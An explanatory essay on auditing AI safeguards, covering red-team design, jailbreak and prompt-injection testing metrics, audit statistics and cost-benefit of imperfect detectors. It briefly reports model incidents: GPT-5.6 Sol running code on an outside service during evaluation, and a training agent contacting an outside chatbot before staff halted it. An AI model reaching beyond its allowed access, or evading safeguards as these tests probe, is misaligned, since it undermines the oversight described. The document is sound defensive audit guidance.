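An *independent adversarial audit* is a test in which outsiders try to cause a defined harm through a deployed system, under rules that everyone agreed on beforehand. Agreeing on rules matters because "red teaming", or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, varies widely in practice. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviewed how companies and researchers red-team AI systems. It found that the purpose was often vague, and that the exercises differed in what the testers attacked, what resources they had and what anyone did with the findings. It argued that red teaming can be valuable, but that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on security theater.

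The charge of security theater is fair when a company announces only that experts tested its product, since that would be true even if three experts had tested it for one afternoon. The charge is weaker if outsiders can check the test's rules and results.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of new models, often before release. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan. The plan is meant for companies that build the most advanced models, but a deployer with a much smaller budget can also work in steps.

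### Define the harm and the attacker

Testers and deployer should agree in writing on what counts as a successful attack. "The agent sends one customer's records to another person" leaves far less room for argument than "the agent misbehaves." The two sides can check a definition by writing ten borderline cases before testing starts and classifying them separately. Without this check, disagreements about the definition surface at the end, when the deployer decides that an embarrassing finding doesn't count.

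The definition should reflect how many successes the attacker needs. For GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026, OpenAI focused on *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), useful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each would make slow progress. A hospital whose agent handles patient records shouldn't copy this criterion, because it wants to prevent even a single leaked file.

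OpenAI also checked whether a jailbreak left the model useful to the attacker. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under the best attack that OpenAI's automated search had found, and 83.6% without the attack. The attack therefore barely reduced the model's capability, and blocking was the only obstacle to it.

The description of the attacker should cover what they know, which accounts and tools they have, how long they can keep trying, and what they lose if an attempt fails. In comments on draft US guidance, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) recommended that subject experts join red teams so that the tests cover realistic misuse.

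It also matters who chooses the harmful requests. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A clean result on the audited company's own list would be less convincing than a bad one, because the company might have trained its detectors on similar requests.

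### Fix the access, the budget and the stopping rule

Testers with *black-box* access see only what an ordinary user sees, while those with *grey-box* access also get some inside information. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI see the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the AI model that checks for violations, and the classifiers' outputs in real time. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours, and these jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

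Real attackers wouldn't have had that inside information, so they would probably have needed longer. But they may have months, while a black-box test might last two weeks, and giving testers inside information makes up for some of the difference. A deployer who can afford only one round should usually choose grey-box access, since a safeguard that survives well-informed testers will probably survive less informed ones. If the deployer can afford both, the black-box round should come first, because testers can't forget what they learn in the grey-box round.

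The audit's budget should specify hours, attempts and money. The amount of effort put into testing is poor evidence of safety on its own. For example, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and AISI's testers still found some in every round of testing.

A stopping rule that fixes the total hours in advance prevents the deployer from ending the test while the results look good, and the testers from continuing until they have something to report. Testers should record when they found their first bypass and then keep testing, because finding one doesn't show how many others exist.

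AISI has released optstop, a tool for automated evaluations that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This approach is defensible as long as the decision to stop doesn't depend on whether the result is favorable.

Readers can often tell that a deployer skipped this step if the final report doesn't state the hours spent on the audit, or if the deadline moved just after a week of bad results.

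### Choose testers with no stake in the result

In-house testers cost less, know the system and can see its confidential details. But airport screeners caught a larger share of the threats carried by local test teams than of those carried by headquarters teams, so in-house results need checking.

Contractors who return for each new model are a common compromise. OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organizations for GPT-5.6 and gave them more than a month, starting on June 3. It prefers long-standing relationships because returning testers already know its policies and safeguards. But these testers may hope for another contract, and OpenAI has already fixed the weaknesses they tend to find. A deployer can hire one returning team and one new team and compare their findings. The TSA's Inspection office bars its covert testers from returning to the same airport within a set period so that screeners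 won't recognize them.

The deployer usually pays the auditor, and a field experiment suggests that this arrangement can make audits less truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less.

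Attacking an AI system takes more judgment than reading a pollution meter, so the effect may be larger or smaller in AI audits, but the arrangement would be easy to copy. Customers of the same filter, or their insurers, could pay into a fund that hires testers at random from an approved list and pays them the same fee whatever the result.

Sharing would also ease the shortage of experts. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing with most of the leading AI companies, that his team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, though doing so took much more effort than before. Few people can do this work, and an ordinary deployer can't expect a government team to test its help desk. But customers of one filter could jointly pay experts to attack it, then have less specialized staff check their own settings and permissions.

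### Test the system that people actually use

An independent test of a model isn't necessarily a test of its safeguards. On December 1, 2026, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports results for OpenAI's newest flagship at the time. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do, and it warned that the results don't reflect public deployment. A deployer who cites "tested by AISI" as evidence that the filters work would be misusing those results.

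CDT asked that red teams work in realistic deployment environments. For a deployer, this means testing a copy of the system that has the same permissions, threshold, and connections to email and databases as the live one, but uses fake customer records. Before the main test, someone should run a few dozen known attacks and harmless requests through both systems. If their verdicts differ, the copy does not match the live system closely enough to be audited in its place.

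Testing layers separately is still a useful supplement to testing the complete system. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) assesses several versions of the model with different safeguards. In a test about evading biological screening, versions with full production safeguards refused every request, while an early version without the separate biology classifiers rarely refused. Testing only the complete system would not have shown how much the refusals depended on the classifiers.

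### Measure more than the miss rate

Five measurements cover most of what a deployer needs:

| Measurement | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Miss rate at the false-alarm rate actually in use | A detector can miss less simply by flagging more |
| Share of scenarios broken within a stated number of tries | Attackers try again |
| Expert hours and cost to the first repeatable bypass | Shows which attackers could afford it |
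| Time until staff notice and respond | Limits the damage and the number of tries |
| Gap between in-house and outside results on the same scenarios | Shows how far to trust future in-house tests |

SecureBio's results for two OpenAI models, given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), illustrate the first. SecureBio counted how many harmful biology requests each safeguarded model failed to refuse and how many benign ones it refused:

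| Model | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% |

The miss rate halved, but the false-alarm rate rose almost fivefold. If scores for harmful and benign requests follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with Sol's results would miss about 14% of harmful requests once its threshold was lowered enough to refuse 4.7% of benign ones. Lowering the threshold could therefore account for the whole improvement, and someone who saw only the miss rates would have no reason to suspect this. The assumption is crude and Sol's 1% false-alarm rate is rounded, so this doesn't establish that Astra's safeguards are no better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

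OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports that the company's monitoring system detected 94.8% of deliberately difficult examples in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, but it gives no false-alarm rates alongside them.

The Astra card includes a test by Gray Swan with 1,810 selected prompt-injection attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol. The test was static, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

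The expert time needed to bypass a system is a useful measure when a determined attacker will eventually succeed. According to the UK government, every system AISI had tested by the time of its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, so a pass-or-fail test would have given them all the same result. AISI also tracked how long its testers took to find a universal jailbreak. A deployer should stop timing only when a bypass is repeatable, for example when it works on eight out of ten new tasks, so that one lucky early success doesn't set the result.

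Staff response matters because it limits how often an attacker can try. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *s* and gets the attacker caught and banned with probability *c*. The chance of succeeding before being banned is then

s / (s + c)

If each try has a 1% chance of success and a 4% chance of getting caught, an attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds 20% of the time. If nobody is watching, the chance of getting caught is zero and a patient attacker always gets in. Attackers who can open new accounts will succeed more often than this calculation predicts, so testers should try opening new accounts too.

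To measure the response time, testers must attack the live system without warning the staff who watch it. One senior person should know about the test and be able to stop it.

### How many attacks are enough

If a detector catches all *n* independent attacks in a test, the 95% upper bound on its true miss rate is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. A detector with miss rate *p* would catch all *n* attacks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no misses in 300 attacks, testers can therefore claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, but with only 30 attacks they can claim no better than "below 10%".

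A few misses don't ruin the test, but they make it longer:

| Misses found | Trials needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The deployer has to choose a row before testing starts. If trials are added after each miss until the numbers look acceptable, a bad detector gets extra chances to pass.

The bound covers only attacks like those tried. If all 300 were in English, it doesn't apply to attacks in Welsh. It also holds only if the attacks are independent, and 300 attacks are often a few dozen ideas in different wordings. With 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and a correlation of 0.5 between the results for wordings of the same idea, the test provides about as much information as 55 independent attacks (300 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5). If no attack succeeds, the upper bound is then about 5.5%, not 1%.

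The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to adaptive attacks, because each try depends on the result of the last. A similar rule works for time. If independent teams work a total of *H* hours without finding a bypass, and the chance of finding one is the same every hour, the average time to a bypass is at least *H*/3 hours with 95% confidence. Four teams that each fail for 40 hours would support a claim that the average is at least about 53 hours. The chance probably rises as testers learn the system, so this is only a rough guide.

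### A small audit plan

Suppose a retailer has an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to $200. A filter screens the emails for planted instructions, and its vendor claims to catch 99% of them. The harm is a refund that nobody is owed, or one customer's address sent to another. The attacker is an outsider who can send emails from ordinary accounts, up to 100 per scenario. Outside experts cost $250 an hour. The results below are invented, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

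| Part of the audit | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless emails, drawn at random from last month | 2,000 | 24 flagged, 1.2% (0.8% to 1.8%) |
| Attacks drawn at random from the outside testers' pool, one try each | 300 | 12 missed, 4% (2% to 7%) |
| In-house team, adaptive attacks on 20 scenarios | 80 hours | 2 scenarios broken, 10% (1% to 32%) |
| Outside team, same scenarios and limits | 80 hours | 7 scenarios broken, 35% (15% to 59%) |
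| Unannounced attacks on the live system | 10 | Staff noticed 4 within a day, 40% (12% to 74%) |

If the vendor's claim were true, we would expect about three misses in 300, so twelve are hard to attribute to chance. The seven scenarios the outside team broke are more worrying. The team's first repeatable bypass took 11 hours, or $2,750 at the experts' rate. An attacker would need only 14 fraudulent refunds to recover that amount.

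The difference between the teams is less certain. If the outsiders broke both of the scenarios that the in-house team broke, the evidence for a difference comes only from the other five. If the teams were equally good, all five would favor the same team by chance about 6% of the time. The retailer has reason to doubt its in-house tests but can't yet say how far off they are.

Besides the 80 hours of attacks, the outsiders might need 60 hours to build the pool, 20 for the live test and 40 to write the report, for a total of 200 hours or $50,000. A retest might add $15,000. If that is too much, the retailer should cut the pool to 100 attacks before it cuts the adaptive hours, because the vendor's own figure is least likely to cover adaptive attacks. With a pool of 100, though, even a test with no failures would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 3%.

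### Report what happened

The TSA's Inspection office redesigned its tests in 2016, and GAO described several safeguards that an AI audit can borrow. The office chooses airports at random, which lets it apply its findings to airports it doesn't visit. The retailer's random draws serve the same purpose, provided the pool is broad.

The office also writes down before testing which results it will exclude, such as tests in which the screener has already faced the same item. Without rules set in advance, someone could discard an unwelcome result afterward by citing a tester's unusual account or a slow server. An AI audit might exclude only attempts made while the system was down, and it should report how many it excluded.

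Finally, the office requires a confidence interval with every detection rate. OpenAI has started reporting these intervals for some tests. In one, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, with an interval of 88.4% to 94.4%.

But an interval doesn't correct for a biased choice of attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, compared Astra's 91.5% with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later, the system card explained that OpenAI had used prompts designed to jailbreak its earlier models, so those models were expected to score low. The test also left out the production classifiers. Astra may well be much more robust, but the 32-point gap exaggerates the improvement if the prompts were chosen because they beat models like Sol.

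A reader also needs to know who tested, for how long, and with what access. OpenAI reported that four private organizations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met its severity criteria. Two months earlier, AISI had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing. The improvement may be real, but the Astra card's section on jailbreak testing lists no safeguard test by AISI and doesn't give the private testers' hours. It says they saw which stage of the safeguards blocked them, but not whether they saw the monitor's reasoning, as GPT-5.6's testers had. The two results aren't comparable because the testers differed and Astra's may have had less access.

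Detailed findings can help attackers, so an audit needs a private report and a public one. GAO issued a classified version of its TSA audit in January 2019 and, in April, a public one that omitted all the detection rates. Most AI audits don't need to withhold that much. An attacker learns little about how to get in from error rates, hours and intervals, so the public report can include them while the attack texts stay in the private one. If a deployer fears that a bad number will attract attackers, it can delay publication until it has fixed the problem, but the contract should set a deadline.

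Testing can also cause harm directly. While attempting an impossible task in AISI's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI has since said it will recommend security controls to outside testers who run higher-risk evaluations. A retailer's auditors need similar precautions on a smaller scale, such as fake records, capped refunds and a way to shut the agent off.

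### Retest with new attacks

Rerunning a successful attack after a fix shows only whether the fix stops that attack. OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in its first internal campaign, and on none after the company added protections. OpenAI reported the 0% as a result for that attack only. It also reproduced and addressed the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

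A retest therefore needs the old attacks, variations on them, and a fresh search by people who are free to try anything. OpenAI did all three for GPT-6 Astra. The earlier cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on its benchmark, and neither did systematic variations. The fresh search found new jailbreaks, missed by the first two steps, that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against those.

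SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how fast a round of testing and fixing can go. The group received access on October 26, 2026, and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the one without biology classifiers refused every request in the test that had exposed the problem. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. A new set of requests would give better evidence of how far the fix extends beyond that test.

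Frequent contact between testers and developers helps developers fix weaknesses. By OpenAI's account, starting in May 2025, AISI attacked its prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week. Such close contact also makes a clean measurement harder, because the system keeps changing and each side learns the other's habits. A deployer can run any number of cooperative rounds, then freeze the system for a final round by testers who took no part in them. It should repeat that final round whenever it changes the model, the threshold or the agent's permissions.

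### What the law requires

Legal duties to test fall mainly on the companies that build the most capable models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't require outside testers. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to using independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used third-party evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by disclosing that.

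*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors with secure access to AI companies' private information verify the companies' safety claims. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

None of these three rules requires a retailer to have anyone attack the filter on its customer-service agent. The retailer may not even be allowed to arrange such an attack, since some commercial screening services restrict adversarial testing in their terms. The best time to negotiate permission to test and to publish the results is before signing the contract.

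## Deciding whether an imperfect detector is worth using

Suppose a vendor claims that its detector catches 98% of attacks, but an audit finds that it stops only 30% of attackers who adapt. The deployer now knows that the advertised figure is a poor guide, but not whether to switch the detector off, since all of those attackers might get through without it.

### What a weak detector can still do

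Many attackers aren't skilled or patient. They copy an attack that worked last year, try it once and move on. Against them, the vendor's 98% may be about right. If 90 of every 100 attackers are like this and the other ten adapt, the detector stops 91 of the 100. The share of damage it prevents could be much lower. If each careless attacker would do $10,000 of damage and each adaptive one $1 million, the detector prevents only 36% of the total.

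A detector can also make attacks more expensive. PIGuard, for example, more than tripled the number of tries an adaptive attacker typically needed. An attacker after money will give up if finding a way past the detector takes $3,000 of work and yields $2,000. This protection disappears once attackers share what they find, since 50 people who split the cost would pay $60 each.

Some people decide not to attack because they expect to get caught. How many are deterred depends on what they believe about the detector and what they would lose. Carrying a gun into an airport can lead to prison, so even a 30% chance of detection may deter someone. Someone who sends a malicious prompt often risks losing only a free account, and can test the detector before doing anything serious. Deterrence is therefore probably weaker for AI filters than for checkpoints.

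Alarms are useful even when they don't stop an attack, because they alert staff to the attempt. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the detector has an independent 30% chance of flagging each one. It will raise at least one alarm in 97% of such attacks, so staff who read the alarms have a good chance of stopping the attacker partway. The deployer can also use the alarm log to help estimate how often attacks happen.

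### The dispute over airport screening

Nobody can count the attacks a detector deterred, so experts can look at the same record and disagree about whether it works. Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, asked two experts about the TSA on its 25th anniversary. Schneier said the most important improvements since the September 11 attacks were reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who know to fight back. "So much of everything else is security theater," he said. His examples included taking off shoes, scanning laptops separately and limiting liquids.

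Jeffrey Price, who teaches aviation at Metropolitan State University of Denver, thinks Schneier overestimates what passengers can do. They may not realize that a hijacking is under way, and the next attackers could bring guns or explosives instead of knives. Price also pointed to January 1973, when the US government introduced screening for all passengers and bags. Hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973.

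That is a striking fall, but hijackings had also been rare before universal screening. William Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted only eight from 1961 through 1967. The number then surged, and a surge can end by itself. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found support for the idea that hijackings are contagious. If they are, anything that interrupted the imitation could have caused a steep fall. They also found that fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime, so screening wasn't the only policy that mattered.

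Screening probably did help. Dugan and colleagues found that new hijacking attempts became less likely once checkpoints had metal detectors and law enforcement. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (Landes, 1977), an earlier version of the economic study, called mandatory screening highly effective. Its cost estimates imply that screening deterred between 21 and 60 hijackings from 1973 to 1976.

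But this evidence compares universal screening with much less screening, so it can't show whether today's rule on liquids does any good. Screeners also caught most of the test objects in 1978 but hardly any in the leaked tests of 2015, although the older objects were probably easier to spot. Even so, a checkpoint that usually catches guns may deter attackers who wouldn't be deterred by one they knew usually missed them.

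Deterred attackers may also choose another target. According to the blog post *Crowdsourcing air hijacking prevention in 1968*, embassy takeovers surged after the crackdown on hijacking, and attackers turned to kidnapping and murdering diplomats elsewhere once embassies had better defenses. A deployer gains little from a filter that drives attackers to a less protected agent in the same company.

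The TSA defended its record to Rahmanan by citing items its officers had found, including a knife in a toothpaste tube and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter. Even a large number of finds can't settle the dispute. If officers find 1,000 weapons, they may have caught 80% of 1,250 or 4% of 25,000. The count also doesn't separate attackers from people who forgot what was in their bags.

Schneier and Price disagree less than they seem to. Schneier prefers federal screeners to poorly paid private contractors and objects mainly to what the TSA makes the screeners do. Price wants more recent tests and sees benefits in "a little bit of theater" if a robust system is behind it.

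### When theater helps

Schneier has also defended some security theater. In the 2007 essay, he described a hospital that put radio tags on newborns so that an alarm would sound if anyone carried a baby out of the maternity ward. The United States had seen about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, or roughly one per 375,000 births, while the infant mortality rate was one in 145. He thought the tags mainly served to reassure mothers, whose fear exceeded the danger, and that this was worth the low cost. He added that the tags protect a hospital in court, because a jury may respond more to a weeping mother than to statistics.

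Excessive fear can lead to bad decisions, such as refusing to fly when the alternatives are more dangerous. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of one of his talks, accepts that security theater can correct such fear but still calls it "a kind of fraud". It also describes an objection from the audience that if the danger later grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate it.

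This objection is serious for AI detectors, because a new attack can make a filter much weaker within weeks. Reassurance is also harmful if it reaches the people who set the precautions. Seeing that a chatbot has a filter might reasonably reassure a bank's customers if the chatbot only gives opening hours, but the engineers who decide whether it can move money need the audited miss rate. A company that reassures customers with a false accuracy figure also risks a case like the one the FTC brought against Workado.

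### Break-even analysis

Deployers rarely know how many attacks to expect. With break-even analysis, they can instead calculate how frequent attacks would have to be for a detector to pay for itself, then judge whether that is plausible. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the method to measures against hijackers who want to crash an airliner into a building. Their formula is

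net benefit = p × C × ΔR − cost

Here p is the yearly probability of an attack that would otherwise succeed, C is the loss it would cause, and ΔR is the reduction in risk from the measure. The measure breaks even when the net benefit is zero, so

break-even p = cost / (C × ΔR)

ΔR includes deterrence, and it counts only what the measure adds to the safeguards already in place. This restriction greatly lowers ΔR for air marshals. Stewart and Mueller assumed that marshals stop nearly every hijacking on the flights they take, but would be on only 10% of hijacked flights. They also estimated that other measures already foil 93% of hijackings. Marshals would therefore stop about a tenth of the remaining 7%, or less than 1% of all hijackings.

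For an attack that causes $50 billion in losses, the results were:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Added risk reduction | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier, for when the cockpit door is open | $13.5 million | 5% | One in about 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | One in about 45 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |

Many of the inputs are rough guesses, so the researchers also tried other values. In every case they considered, the second barrier broke even at a 4.5% or lower chance of an attack each year. Even if both the loss from an attack and the marshals' effect were twice as large, marshals would break even only with more than one attack every two years.

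The model partly supports Schneier. It assigns the checkpoint a 10% chance of stopping a hijacker and the reinforced cockpit door 75%. By its formula, removing the checkpoint lowers the chance of foiling a hijacking only from 93.4% to 92.6%, while removing the door lowers it to 73.4%. The same researchers' *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Full Body Scanners* (Stewart and Mueller, 2011) had cited their earlier finding that reinforced doors are very cost-effective.

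These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If the checkpoint's chance is 50%, as another study expected, it contributes nearly four percentage points instead of less than one. A study cited in the paper also supports Price's doubts about passengers. It gave them no credit because trained attackers could get through an open cockpit door in seconds. The model also leaves out bombs, which a locked door can't stop.

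A security measure can work and still cost too much. Landes put the net cost of airline passenger screening at $194 million from 1973 to 1976, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million per hijacking deterred, without counting passengers' time. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) told the TSA that body scanners don't reduce risk enough to justify their cost, even if they work well.

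Now suppose the detector with the disappointing audit costs $200,000 a year, and a successful attack would cost the deployer $5 million.

| Assumption | Attacks stopped | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's figure | 98% | One in about 25 years |
| Audited figure | 30% | One in about 7.5 years |
| Audited figure, plus 20% of attackers deterred | 44% | One in 11 years |
| Other safeguards already stop most of the same attacks | 10% more | One in 2.5 years |

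A deployer who expects one attack in 15 years would buy the detector if they used the vendor's figure, but not if they used any of the others.

Here, an attack means all of one attacker's tries. The 30% figure is realistic only if the first alarm ends the attack, for example because staff close the account. If attackers can continue after an alarm, a detector that misses 70% of tries will stop almost nobody.

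Critics of this kind of analysis object that intelligent attackers adapt, so their chance of success isn't fixed. Stewart and Mueller answer that many terrorists plan badly and learn slowly. That answer is less convincing for AI systems, where an attacker may fail hundreds of times with little consequence. The detection rate in the formula should therefore come from a test in which attackers adapt to the detector.

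The formula also treats a $5 million loss as 25 times as bad as a $200,000 one. This is reasonable for a government, which can absorb large losses. But if a $5 million loss would bankrupt a small company, the company may sensibly pay for a detector that doesn't break even on average.

### Comparing the alternatives

So far the example has compared the detector mostly with no protection, but the deployer could spend the money on something else. Suppose it expects one attack every five years. For $100,000 a year, it could add a different safeguard, such as human approval of large payments, that independently stops half of all attacks. Or it could cut the AI agent's permissions, which would reduce the cost of an attack from $5 million to $1 million but slow ordinary work, at a cost of $150,000 a year.

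| Arrangement | Expected yearly attack losses | Yearly cost of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Detector | $700,000 | $200,000 | $900,000 |
| Detector and human approval | $350,000 | $300,000 | $650,000 |
| Human approval alone | $500,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Detector and fewer permissions | $140,000 | $350,000 | $490,000 |
| Fewer permissions alone | $200,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 |

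The detector is better than nothing, but either alternative costs less on its own than with the detector added. If the deployer expected an attack every year, the detector would be worth adding to either one.

Cutting permissions is usually the first option to consider, because it limits the damage from attacks that no detector recognizes. It also reverses any increase in exposure that came from trusting the 98% figure. If the agent can't do its job with fewer permissions, a safeguard that works differently from the detector is the better choice.

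A detector that blocks too many harmless requests may still be worth keeping if it is set to raise alerts without blocking anything. This works only if somebody has the time to read the alerts and the authority to stop the system. Otherwise, the logged alerts will be useful mainly for investigating an attack after it has happened.

Dropping the detector makes sense if the break-even rate is far above any plausible rate of attack, but the deployer should first check past alarms for real attacks that only this detector caught. Managers may still resist dropping it. A policy analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that decision-makers are too afraid of how people will react if they relax security measures that aren't cost-effective. A manager who removes a filter a month before an attack will probably be blamed, even if the filter would have missed the attack.

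### Recording the decision

A written record gives that manager some protection, and it lets a successor see when the reasons no longer hold. For the invented deployer it could be this short:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claimed detection rate | 98%, from the vendor's static test |
| Audited detection rate | 30 of 100 adaptive attackers stopped (95% interval 21% to 40%), with 2% of harmless requests flagged |
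| Assumptions | One attack in five years, costing $5 million |
| Decision | Limit the agent's payments; keep the detector only as an alarm until the contract ends in June |
| Who acts, and by when | The head of payments sets the limit by March 1, or the agent loses access to payments |
| Conditions for a retest | A new model, threshold or permission, a newly published bypass, or six months |

The interval matters because the break-even rate could be anywhere from one attack every ten years to one about every five years. The deadline includes a consequence for missing it because fixes can otherwise remain unfinished for years, as several of the TSA's did.

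AI companies have begun to write much longer arguments of this kind. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, which engineers already use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced training runs can continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in the older industries.

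In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company bases each stage of a model's use on evidence. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release, according to a Japanese news report on the process, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

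OpenAI had already done something similar in August, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence about how its models behave, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

OpenAI asks for different evidence at each stage from research to release. During research, it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it relies on isolating and monitoring the model. Before employees can use the model outside that isolation, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Outside testers also evaluate the most capable models before release.

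A safety case needs more than a detection rate, as an incident on September 20 shows. An agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, so the incident would count as a success in a detection rate. But the job ran for about another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now stops such jobs automatically, and that a central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

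The main weakness of the arrangement is that OpenAI judges its own evidence, although a board committee oversees the process. The company has started to bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' behavior, safeguards and monitoring. A smaller deployer can guard against bias in its own judgment by writing down, before the audit, which result would make it cut permissions or delay a launch.

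### Publishing the weakness

The deployer also has to decide who may see the audited 30% figure. Publishing it could attract attackers and weaken deterrence. In the example, if a fifth of attackers stayed away only because they believed the 98% figure, publication would bring them back, and the detector would break even only if an attack came at least every 7.5 years, instead of every 11.

But that deterrence lasts only until attackers test the filter, which is often easy. Meanwhile, customers who still believe the 98% figure may trust the system with more data, and other companies may buy the same filter. Secrecy is easiest to justify for a weakness that outsiders would struggle to find and the deployer can fix quickly.

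Harper and colleagues argued that the TSA could publish its analyses of risks, costs and benefits without revealing technical details that it may properly keep confidential. By the same reasoning, a deployer could publish the claimed and audited rates and its decision, but not the attacks that worked. It must still share anything it withholds from the public with the people who have to fix the problem. The Department of Homeland Security failed to do this in 2025 when it kept a covert-test finding from the TSA's leaders.

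日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and discloses them where it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. This is more open than leaving the choice to the team whose safeguard failed, but the company still decides what the public learns. OpenAI's rules for outside assessors include set periods for disclosure and publication. A deployer could agree on similar terms with its auditor before testing begins. For example, they could agree to publish the detector's rates after 90 days unless someone who isn't responsible for the detector approves a delay.
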